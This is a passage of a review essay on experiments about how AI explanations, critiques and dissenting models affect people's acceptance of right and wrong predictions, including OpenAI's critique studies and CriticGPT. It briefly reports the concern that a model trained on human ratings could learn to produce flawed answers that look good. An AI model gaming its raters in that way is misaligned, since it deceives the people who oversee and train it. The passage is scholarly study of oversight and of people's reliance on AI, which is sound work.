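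The trace and the summary did not differ significantly from the for-and-against text on any of these outcomes. The team did not compare the trace, the summary or the justification with the prediction-only condition, so it did not test the differences behind its claims that these explanations made people more accepting. It also did not test whether the effect of explanation type depended on whether the AI's prediction was correct.

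There are reasons to doubt both significant results. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for 12 comparisons, and the reported intervals are oddly narrow. A simple calculation from the raw counts gives wider intervals, about 0.50 to 1.11 for the first odds ratio and 0.89 to 2.75 for the second, and both include 1 (no difference). A model that accounts for similarity among one person's answers would normally give even wider intervals, and the paper does not explain why its intervals are narrower. In a simpler comparison in the same appendix, the interval for the for-and-against group's accuracy advantage over prediction-only runs from −2.6 to +17.0 points.

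The evidence looks a little stronger for participants who could not solve the problem at once, the group the experiment was designed for. The first three columns below show accuracy by how well participants said they knew the problem. The last column combines the second and third, using counts reconstructed from the published percentages.

| Group | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it | Did not claim to know it |
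|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% | 47.1% of 157 judgments |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 54.5% of 176 |
| Justification | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% of 187 |
| For-and-against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% | 60.3% of 179 |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% | 60.3% of 189 |

By chance, the prediction-only group had more people who claimed to know the answer. They made 35 of its judgments, compared with 11 to 24 in each of the other groups, and most of them judged correctly. This made the bare prediction look better than it would have in evenly matched groups. Without those judgments, the for-and-against text and the trace are each 13 points ahead of prediction-only, with a margin of error of about ±11 points.

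That is the best evidence in the experiment that explanations helped, but it comes from a subset that nobody chose in advance, and the margin again depends on treating the judgments as independent. Part of the gap also arises because the prediction-only group scored below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Palod and colleagues say that the for-and-against text helps most when people are unsure whether they can solve the problem. But among people who might have solved it with time, that text leads the trace by about two judgments, and among those who could not solve it, the trace is ahead.

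None of these margins allow for the small number of shared problems. Each of the two wrong answers that everyone saw made up a quarter of the wrong-answer judgments in its group, so unusually good objections to one of them could have made the for-and-against text look more effective than it is.

### What participants found helpful

After judging each answer, participants in the four explanation groups said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. They rated the justification helpful most often, at 83.0%, even though DeepSeek V3 had written it without seeing how R1 reached the answer. They rated the trace helpful least often, although it was the only text R1 had produced on the way to its answer. The differences in helpfulness are much clearer than those in accuracy. Compared with the for-and-against text, the odds of a "helpful" rating were 2.80 times as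 high for the justification and 0.41 times as high for the trace (p < 0.001 for both).

Combining the published percentages shows how often people rated each explanation helpful when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

| Explanation | Rated helpful when the AI was right | Rated helpful when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | 84% | 82% |
| For-and-against | 76% | 69% |
| Summary | 66% | 62% |
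| Reasoning trace | 62% | 51% |

People rated the justification almost as helpful for wrong answers as for right ones. A product team that collected only these ratings would choose the justification and get almost no warning of the AI's errors.

People accepted 86.7% of the answers whose trace they called helpful and 35.6% of the others. Palod and colleagues take this to mean that a satisfying trace convinces people that the answer is right. But participants rated the trace after giving their verdict, so they may also have called it helpful because they had just accepted its answer. People were more accurate when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7%) than when they found it helpful (55.8%). With the for-and-against text, they were more accurate when they found it helpful (64.0%) than when they found it unhelpful (50.9%).

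### Objections on their own

Since nobody read objections alone, the experiment cannot show whether the objections caused the effects of the for-and-against text. That text could be twice as long as the justification, and its supporting half was more tentative because the prompt was to explain why the answer "might be correct", not why it "is correct". A group that saw only objections would help to separate these effects.

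The objections in the calculus example described earlier also differ from most critiques because they only list mistakes R1 could have made. If the objections to wrong answers identified an actual mistake, even a reader who couldn't solve the problem might notice the difference. That could explain why readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones without doubting the answers more overall, but Palod and colleagues did not test it.

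Other experiments fill some of the gaps. The review experiment in *Dissenting Explanations* had a fourth group that read a single explanation mixing evidence for and against the verdict, but it too lacked a group that read only the dissent. Warren and colleagues let people choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, and asked those who chose research whether they disbelieved the AI or just needed more information. This separates disbelief from caution, which a yes-or-no judgment like the one in the false-trust experiment cannot do. But neither of the explanations they tested was a critique.

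*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes the interaction test that the false-trust experiment lacks. When the prediction was wrong, participants' accuracy was 33.7% with or without an explanation. When it was right, accuracy fell from 64.8% without an explanation to 62.0% with one. The effect of explanations did not differ significantly between right and wrong predictions, but the interval for the interaction's odds ratio, 0.37 to 1.86, is wide enough to include a large difference in either direction.

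## What does a bare prediction do to accuracy, and what does a supporting explanation add?

The false-trust experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show the effect of an AI's answer on its own. Measuring that effect requires a group that never sees the answer, or people who judge each case both with and without it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) used the first method in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They also let participants decline to answer, which most such experiments don't allow.

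### Wrong answers to obscure questions

In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details too minor to appear in most online text, because language models tend to make them up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, did so almost every time. People in the AI groups could ask for its reply to each question in the first four experiments and saw it automatically in the fifth. The table shows the results when participants had no money at stake.

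| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (live model) | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1b (recorded replies) | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2 (confidence ratings added) | 17% | 1% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| 3 (no confidence ratings) | 32% | 2% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| 4 (automatic replies) | 35% | 1% | 27.1% | 7.2% |

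Across the last three experiments, accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it, and the share of wrong answers rose from about 45% to 89%. Roughly 26 points of that increase came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer. The other 18 came from a drop in correct answers, so the AI must have led some people to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have been right.

Almost all the recorded replies were wrong, but one or two matched the team's answer key. One of the three replies about the colour of a cartoon turtle was "green", which the key accepts. Another reply described the football kit as white with dark blue trim, and the key accepts "white". Someone who copied every reply would therefore have scored between 5.6% and 11.1%, depending on how the coders treated the kit. The group with automatic replies scored 7.2%, which is consistent with near-total copying but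 also with a mixture of copying and bad guesses.

*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) measured confidence only in experiment 2, where the average rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Refusals explain little of this gap, because even if everyone who declined to answer had rated their confidence at zero, the average among those who answered without AI would have been about 36. The paper also reports that refusals fell from 44% to 3%, but in a different experiment.

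Marcoccia and colleagues also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining. This made people with AI more careful. In experiment 3, they requested an average of 4.5 replies out of six, down from 5.3. In experiment 4, their accuracy doubled to 14.3%, and they declined 7% of the time. Even so, at those rates, a person with AI would lose about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for a person without AI.

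Selecting questions that the AI gets wrong makes the harm of following it easy to see. It also means that good answers from the AI can't explain why participants refused to answer less often. But participants had little reason to suspect that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model. Someone who has found chatbots reliable elsewhere has a reason to trust a reply about a film, and to stop saying "I don't know" once she has it. The experiments show that this trust was harmful here, but not that it was unreasonable.

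The selected questions also can't show how AI affects accuracy in general, because almost none of the predictions were correct. The experiments measure overreliance, but not what people gain when the AI is right. If participants copied correct replies as readily as wrong ones, their accuracy would rise far above 27.5%. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. The team acknowledges that refusals might fall less with an AI that is usually correct.

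Some replies gave only a prediction, such as a colour or an animal, while others included a supporting detail. One wrong reply gave a character's hairstyle as finger waves and added that these were popular in the 1930s, when the film is set. The experiments therefore compare a short AI reply, rather than a strictly bare prediction, with no reply, and the supporting details may account for part of the effect.

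### Skin photographs and an AI that is usually right

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training whether skin photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged each of 12 images once with AI and once without it. The AI classified 10 of the images correctly and 2 wrongly.

One group saw only the AI's verdict and its confidence. The other groups saw either a heat map of the image areas that had influenced the verdict, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. GPT-4V was justifying verdicts made by a separate classifier. The figures below are percentage-point changes from judgments made without AI.

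| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Most of the gain and most of the loss also appeared with the basic display, though press reports have focused on the last row. The written explanation added 4.8 points to the gain and 6.5 points to the loss. In the team's statistical model, the extra loss is 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.3, so it could be very small.

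Written explanations led to higher overall accuracy than the basic display because the AI was right five times in six. If the changes in the table held at other levels of AI accuracy, written explanations would be better whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Below that, the basic display would be better, but people would do better still to ignore the AI. Across all displays, participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. They would have scored 83.3% if they had copied the AI every time.

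Accuracy without AI is an imperfect baseline because only half of the participants judged each image alone before they saw the AI's output. The others saw the output first and then judged the image again with it hidden. Seeing the output first led to worse results when the AI was wrong.

The team also gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task, which was to name the disease in each photograph with help from a list of 445 conditions. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The basic display raised this by 25.8 percentage points. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a report on the version published in *Nature Medicine*, the written explanation raised it by 17.7 points. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, so there is no evidence in this experiment that the written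 explanation made physicians more accurate than the basic display did. The explanation did make their confidence match more closely whether they were right.

An older experiment with clinicians, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), had similar results. Compared with AI support without explanations, explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses but did not make those diagnoses more accurate.

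Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians resist wrong AI advice that misleads lay people. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, more cautiously says that the effect fades sharply with clinical training but doesn't disappear. The physicians' low starting accuracy may explain part of this apparent resistance. They started out right about one time in nine, so bad advice couldn't lower their accuracy much, whereas the lay participants started at nearly 70%. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly because their tasks differed.

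### Reasons, links and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of reasons from that of sources. In an August 2024 experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, helped by a fictional AI called Theta. Theta gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of reasons, with three links to sources, or with both. Every participant saw each of these four formats twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

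The researchers had ChatGPT-4o write the reasons by asking it, for each question, why the correct answer was correct and then why the incorrect answer was correct. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta, and the discrimination and accuracy calculated from those rates.

| Display | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discrimination (points) | Accuracy |
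|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 | 51.5% |

People who saw only the prediction agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only those that most people in a pilot test had got wrong, so the false answer usually seemed more plausible than the true one. Many people would therefore have given the same wrong answers without Theta.

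Explanations raised users' agreement with correct answers by 8.8 points and with wrong answers by 6.7 points, averaged over the displays with and without links. The gap in agreement between correct and wrong answers, which measures how well users told them apart, therefore grew by about 2 points. The margin of error is roughly ±7 points if we treat the answers as independent, so the result is consistent with either no improvement or a modest one.

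The team reports a significant interaction between explanation and the correctness of the AI's answer, but the outcome is participants' accuracy. Explanations could produce that interaction just by making participants agree more with every answer, right or wrong. The test of discrimination described earlier needs agreement as the outcome, and the team lists no such interaction for explanations among its significant results.

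Without an explanation, links raised agreement with correct answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, and the interaction was significant. Agreement with wrong answers was almost 9 points higher when people had both links and an explanation than when they had links alone.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link in the four tasks that had them. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked a link, 24.2% if they had links but didn't click, and 19.5% if they had no links. Clicking probably helped, since the linked pages were mostly accurate, but people who click may also be more careful to begin with.

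Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta's answer to one question was that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is only about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers did not plant these contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions, such as a less believable wrong answer, could have caused part of the difference.

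### Does more persuasive writing persuade more?

If explanations work by persuasion, a more persuasive one should win more agreement. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether students would pass a course, and half predicted whether people in census records earned above a threshold. In each half, one group saw only GPT-4o's prediction. Three other groups also read an explanation, which was neutral for one group, persuasive for another, and extreme for the third. The prompt for the extreme version requested "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

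The three texts supported the same predictions and had similar average lengths, but they differed in tone. For a 28-year-old manager who worked part-time, the neutral explanation listed her occupation, education and investment gains as signs of a high income. The extreme version praised her for wielding her degree "like a sword of triumph".

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. Reliance was also higher with the persuasive version, but not significantly, and it dropped back somewhat with the extreme version. The results supported neither of the team's advance predictions, that stronger persuasion would increase reliance and that it would reduce accuracy.

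In a later, exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues split reliance by whether the AI was right. People who saw only the prediction followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. In the explanation groups, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. The team published this breakdown as a graph, without the numbers or a statistical test. The pattern still fits the unchanged accuracy, though an equal rise in both kinds of reliance should have made people slightly more accurate, because GPT-4o was right roughly 70% of the time.

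The researchers also counted how many participants were more accurate than the AI. A participant who follows every prediction can only match the AI's accuracy. To exceed it, she must reject more wrong predictions than right ones.

| Display | People who beat the AI, out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | 24 | 30.0% |
| Neutral explanation | 25 | 31.2% |
| Persuasive explanation | 18 | 22.5% |
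| Extreme explanation | 19 | 23.8% |

The shares are lower for the two persuasive styles, but the differences are not significant. Combining the groups in pairs gives a gap of 7.5 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which few users do outside an experiment. Even with this feedback, those who saw explanations gained no clear advantage across 20 decisions.

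### Why do reasons raise acceptance?

In both the skin and the factual-question experiments, a supporting explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong predictions. This may be because people take a fluent paragraph with specific details as a sign that the system is competent, and pay little attention to the argument. Or they may read the argument and find it convincing, even when the answer is wrong.

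The accounts lead to different remedies. If the mere presence of an explanation persuades users, better reasons won't protect them, and designers might help them more by leaving the explanation out. If the content persuades them, changing it should change their decisions, and users with relevant knowledge should be harder to mislead.

Some participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues treated missing reasons as a warning, although Theta's bare answers were right exactly as often as its explained ones. Twenty-eight wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one found such answers "too hard to trust". Twenty-nine wrote that they had gone against it when it gave no links. In an earlier session with the same team, a participant said they could rely on ChatGPT more when it explained more.

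The skin experiment supports the same conclusion. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, lay people's accuracy improved more with written explanations than with heat maps or similar images, and this advantage was more noticeable among explanations the dermatologists rated poor. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Persuasion could explain this too, since a vague description fits almost any mole, and readers who check it against the photograph will find a match.

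In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, neutral text raised reliance at least as much as text written to persuade, which is harder to explain by persuasion. Two results described earlier also favour the first account. Random highlights helped people spot fake reviews almost as much as meaningful ones did, and most people in the student experiment missed an instruction hidden in an explanation.

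But people do pay some attention to the content. The contradictions about Brazil and other topics seem to have put some readers off, and 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself. Readers of the extreme explanations followed the AI less than readers of the neutral version did. They also took longer to decide, even though timing started only once the whole text was on the screen, so they had evidently noticed something about the writing, though perhaps only its tone.

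In one case from the skin experiment, the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, and a lay person who checked the photograph would have seen it. But she would not have known that harmless moles can also be asymmetric, so even a careful reader could have accepted the wrong diagnosis.

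Participants who saw an explanation without links rated Theta's justification 5.52 out of 7 when its answer was correct and 5.51 when it was wrong. They may have rated the mere presence of reasons, or the arguments for correct and wrong answers may have been equally competent.

The results suggest that many people read explanations lightly, noticing that one is there and seems specific, and reconsidering only if something in it looks wrong. This would explain why contradictions lowered agreement yet left it at 70%, and why propaganda did no better than plain prose. None of these experiments can confirm this interpretation, because none showed people text of similar length and fluency that gave no reasons for the answer. Comparing such filler with a real explanation of the same prediction would show how much of any rise in acceptance comes from the reasons and how much from the presence of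 text.

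## Do critiques help people catch wrong predictions?

If reasons for an answer make people more willing to accept it whether or not it is right, one remedy is to give them reasons to doubt it. By 2018, researchers had proposed several ways to use AI to help people judge AI output, including debates between two models. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested one of the simplest, written critiques. Developers train language models partly on human ratings, and the team was concerned that if raters overlook mistakes, a model could learn to write answers that look good but are flawed.

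### Critics for labellers and code reviewers

The participants were labellers, people who write and rate training data. Each read a summary of one aspect of a long text and listed every flaw they could find. In the assisted condition, they also saw up to eight critiques from a fine-tuned model and could adopt any of them with a click. The model wrote some of the summaries. Labellers wrote the rest, either as well as they could or with a deliberately planted flaw that was hard to spot.

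The planted flaws provide the clearest test, because the person who planted each one could check whether others had found it. Labellers found 45% of them with critiques and 27% without, a difference of 18 points with a margin of error of about ±14 points.

Labellers might have adopted whatever the model offered, so Saunders and colleagues also asked the writers of the misleading summaries which critiques were valid. They judged 71% valid when labellers had assistance and 73% when they did not. Assisted labellers submitted more critiques, so the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the published shares imply that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

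The experiment can't show whether critiques make people reject good answers, because every misleading summary had a flaw. Labellers who saw critiques found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for those who didn't, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The team had no independent count of how many of these summaries were flawed, so the lower ratings could reflect better judgment or too much suspicion. There were also signs that the model could often identify a poor summary without naming its flaw, so a critique that names no serious problem is weak evidence that the answer is right.

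Two years later, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the idea to code by training a critic, CriticGPT, from a GPT-4 model. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The team used these rankings to train CriticGPT to write critiques that people would rate highly.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors paid to review the same code. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Others, who compared critiques without knowing their source, preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones in 63% of cases when the code contained a natural error and in more than 80% when it contained an inserted bug. A person had already caught each of the natural errors, so they were probably easier for people to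 find. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform the critic.

CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The team could adjust this balance without retraining the model. For each piece of code, they generated 28 critiques and picked the one with the highest score. The score was the critique's predicted human rating plus a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. The team did not know which setting would be best for human reviewers.

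Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments. Their critiques were more complete than those of people working alone, and had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own.

These tests used only code with a known bug, so they can't show how often a critique leads someone to reject working code. The nearest evidence comes from ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in such an answer, a contractor who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The 24% figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so the gap is not purely an effect of reading critiques.

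### A second model that disagrees

Labellers and code reviewers know that their job is to find mistakes. Most users instead have to decide whether to accept an answer, and the remaining experiments involve this kind of decision.

In *Dissenting Explanations*, 178 people judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a simple text classifier. The classifier was right about 87% of reviews in general, but the team picked reviews on which a second model disagreed with it, and it was right about only 12 of those 20. One group saw only the classifier's prediction, and another saw a single explanation that mixed evidence for both sides. A third group saw the prediction with the words that supported it highlighted, and a fourth also saw the second model's opposite prediction with its own highlights.

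Participants who saw the dissenting verdict accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than those who saw only the supporting explanation (p < 0.001) or one model's evidence for both sides (p = 0.009). Learning that another model disagreed therefore seems to have had an effect beyond that of seeing evidence for both sides. Participants who saw the dissenting verdict also reported the least trust in the AI. The researchers published the acceptance rates only as a graph and did not report separately how often people accepted correct predictions.

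They argue that dissent can't simply have made people reject more of both the correct and the wrong predictions, because accuracy did not fall significantly. But with 12 correct predictions and 8 wrong ones, accuracy would stay the same if the acceptance rate for correct predictions fell two-thirds as much as the rate for wrong ones.

Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, gives a rough estimate of how often people accepted wrong predictions. Kappa between participants and the classifier was 0.34 with the supporting explanation. It was 0.115 for a separate group who worked without AI, and the dissent group was close to that level. The estimate assumes that chance agreement was about 50% and that every group was right about 61% of the time, as the people without AI were. Under those assumptions, dissent lowered acceptance of wrong predictions from about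 58% to 43%, and of correct ones from about 73% to 64%. On these figures, dissent mostly cancelled the AI's influence and left people with their own judgment. One participant in the dissent group described checking the AI briefly and then going with their own view.

That did no harm here because the classifier was no more accurate than the participants on these 20 reviews. Showing a dissenting explanation with every prediction would do more harm if the AI were more accurate.

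The two models disagreed on only 10% of reviews, so most predictions would have no natural dissent. The researchers devised ways to create dissent for any chosen review. In one method, they trained a new model on only 160 reviews plus the chosen one with the opposite label. The new model gave the opposite verdict on the chosen review 98.7% of the time and was still 78% accurate overall. But if a system can produce a dissenting model for nearly every prediction, users can infer almost nothing from the dissent about whether the prediction is wrong.

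### Both sides of a claim

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had GPT-3.5 argue both sides of a claim. Their 80 participants each judged whether 20 claims were true. Half were, and all had been written by people, using Wikipedia articles, to fool other people. The participants were split into five groups of 16. The first saw only the claims, and the second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system ranked most relevant. The third read GPT-3.5's verdict with a short explanation, and the fourth read both the explanation and the paragraphs. The fifth read GPT-3.5's arguments that the claim was true and that it was false, side by side, with no overall verdict.

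GPT-3.5's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as GPT-3.5, whether or not they had seen its verdict.

| What people saw | Agreed when GPT-3.5 was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Discrimination (points) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 | 59% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 46% | 33 | 73% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 | 74% |
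| Explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 57% | 30 | about 77% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 44% | 29 | about 69% |

The last two accuracy figures are estimates from the other columns, and could be a couple of points off.

Compared with the one-sided explanation, the two-sided version lowered users' agreement with wrong verdicts by 21 percentage points and with correct ones by 14. Both changes were statistically significant, but the sample was so small that the margins of error are about ±16 and ±10 points. Users got better at telling wrong verdicts from correct ones, but their overall accuracy probably fell because GPT-3.5 was right more than three times as often as it was wrong.

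Unlike the one-sided version, the two-sided version included objections and gave no verdict, so agreement may have fallen partly because users had no verdict to copy. The missing verdict also means the experiment doesn't test what happens when a user reads a critique of an answer the AI has given.

Participants' comments suggest how they chose between the arguments. About 42% of the comments were about which side was more convincing, and 27% were about both sides pointing to the same answer. GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side even when told to, which gave readers a useful clue. It could also make up evidence. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins, the supporting argument repeated the ranking as if it came from Wikipedia, while the opposing argument correctly put him fifth. A reader without the source had no good way to choose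 between them.

The objections could be just as bad. For a true claim that one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons, GPT-3.5 generated an objection that counted proposed missions as visits and treated having 14 moons as contradicting having more than 13.

The two-sided arguments did not significantly improve on the Wikipedia paragraphs. People who read the paragraphs agreed with 79% of correct verdicts and 46% of wrong ones, compared with 73% and 44% for people who read the two-sided arguments. The paragraphs took about 2.5 minutes per claim to read, compared with 1 minute for the one-sided explanation. Adding the one-sided explanation to the paragraphs raised agreement with correct verdicts by 8 percentage points and with wrong ones by 11, but neither change was significant. Si and colleagues conclude that the paragraphs remain the more reliable aid.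 However, the search missed some of the evidence needed to judge about one claim in five.

### Objections only for trusting users

A critique might have fewer drawbacks if only the people most likely to accept a wrong answer saw it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried this with lay people answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, answered again and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

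These ratings predicted whether doctors would switch to the AI's wrong diagnoses. Doctors who had first given a different answer switched 26% of the time when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

Srinivasan and Thomason then compared three conditions: no explanation, a counter-explanation with every prediction, and a counter-explanation only when the participant's last trust rating was 9 or 10. GPT-4o wrote the counter-explanations in advance. Each one first endorsed the prediction and then gave one or two reasons it might be wrong. For example, one supported a diagnosis of acute laryngitis but added that the child's pain was around the tonsil, which could suggest a different throat infection. The AI was simulated, and its predictions were right 71% of the time in two versions of the experiment and 64% in a third, where its stated confidence was too high.

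Across the three versions, counter-explanations shown only when users' trust was high cut overreliance at those moments by 10 to 23% and raised accuracy by 8 to 20%. The paper doesn't separately report underreliance, the rejection of correct predictions, but the sum of overreliance and underreliance fell by 19 to 36%. Since the sum fell by more than overreliance did, people in at least one version must have rejected fewer correct predictions after reading why those predictions might be wrong. The endorsement at the start of each counter-explanation may have reassured them.

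Showing counter-explanations with every prediction helped less. When the AI was overconfident, people whose trust was high did worse with these constant counter-explanations than with no explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people read counter-explanations less closely when they see them every time.

These results warrant caution. The groups had only 20 or 30 people each, and the comparison covers only the moments when trust was high. Earlier objections can change who still trusts the AI later, so the people in those moments may differ between conditions. When the team calculated rates for each person, most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough cases at high or low trust to measure overreliance or underreliance.

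A delay may also explain part of the benefit. In a separate test on the science questions, a ten-second wait before the final answer reduced trusting users' overreliance, even though they were shown no objection to the AI's answer. The supporting explanations in a related experiment came with a 15-second wait. If the counter-explanations did too, people may have reconsidered partly because they had to wait.

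A final test replaced the simulation with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. At high trust, overreliance was 42.4% with adaptive explanations and 56.4% without. The paper gives no significance test for this difference and no separate figure for correct answers at high trust. To produce the objections, the team had the model answer each question ten times and took the majority answer as its prediction. If any attempt had reached the other answer, they showed the user reasoning for it. Users therefore saw an objection only when the attempts disagreed, which is itself some evidence that the prediction may be wrong.

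This depends on knowing how much the user trusts the AI at each moment. In the experiments, users reported their trust after every question. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer high trust from users' past results with the AI, no method had an F1 score above 0.5, where 1 is perfect.

### Criticism of the user's reasoning

The AI can also criticise the user's reasoning without showing its own answer. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) tested such a system with 402 people, who predicted whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price.

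Each user first predicted the price, selected the facts behind the prediction (such as living area or kitchen quality) and rated their confidence. The system then used a simple statistical model to check whether the user had left out an important fact, relied on one that did not support the prediction, or overlooked facts that pointed to a different price.

Suppose a user predicted a high price for a house because it was large. The system might prompt her to say how her confidence would change if she also considered the building's age. After she answered, it would show her how much that fact changed the model's confidence in her prediction, and how often similar houses in the data had sold at that price. She could then revise her argument or her prediction, without ever seeing the price the model predicted.

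Another group received the usual help, which was the model's prediction, its confidence and the facts that most influenced the prediction. A third group saw evidence for and against each price category but not the model's prediction, and a fourth worked without AI. The model was right in eight of the ten tasks with assistance.

| | Recommendation with reasons | Criticism of the user's reasoning |
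|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the model when it was right | 79.8% | 71.9% |
| Same answer as the model when it was wrong | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Discrimination (points) | 12.8 | 17.6 |

With the criticism, agreement with the model fell by eight points when the model was right and by 13 points when it was wrong. Both falls were significant. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these two groups, but the agreement rates imply that it was at least 3.8 points lower with the criticism. With a model that is 80% accurate, the eight-point fall lowers people's overall accuracy by 6.3 points. The 13-point fall raises it by at most 2.5 points, because someone who avoids the model's wrong category may still choose another wrong one. People also rated the criticism as more mentally demanding than the recommendation.

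Users of the critical system could not see the model's prediction, so "overreliance" here means only that they gave the same wrong answer. They may have reached it by themselves, or the criticism, which came from the same model, may have steered them to it. The paper doesn't report how often people without AI matched the model, which would help to separate these explanations. Hiding the prediction can't explain the whole difference, though, because the group that saw evidence for every price wasn't shown a prediction either. When people in that group had first chosen differently from the model, they switched to its answer 39% of the time, compared with 24% for people whose reasoning the system criticised.

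The benefit also seems to depend on the user. People who knew something about the housing market agreed with wrong predictions significantly less often when they got criticism than when they got a recommendation, but people who knew little about it did not. There was also a significant reduction among people with at least a bachelor's degree, but not among those without one. Tian and colleagues tested several subgroups, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

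### When is it worth obeying a critic?

A simple model shows how much the cost on correct predictions matters. Suppose that a task has two options and that a user accepts every prediction unless the critic objects, in which case she chooses the other option. With p again as the share of predictions that are correct, let h be the share of wrong predictions the critic objects to, and f the share of correct ones it objects to. Then

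accuracy = p·(1 − f) + (1 − p)·h

Without the critic, her accuracy would be p. The critic therefore changes it by (1 − p)·h − p·f, and helps only if

(1 − p)·h > p·f

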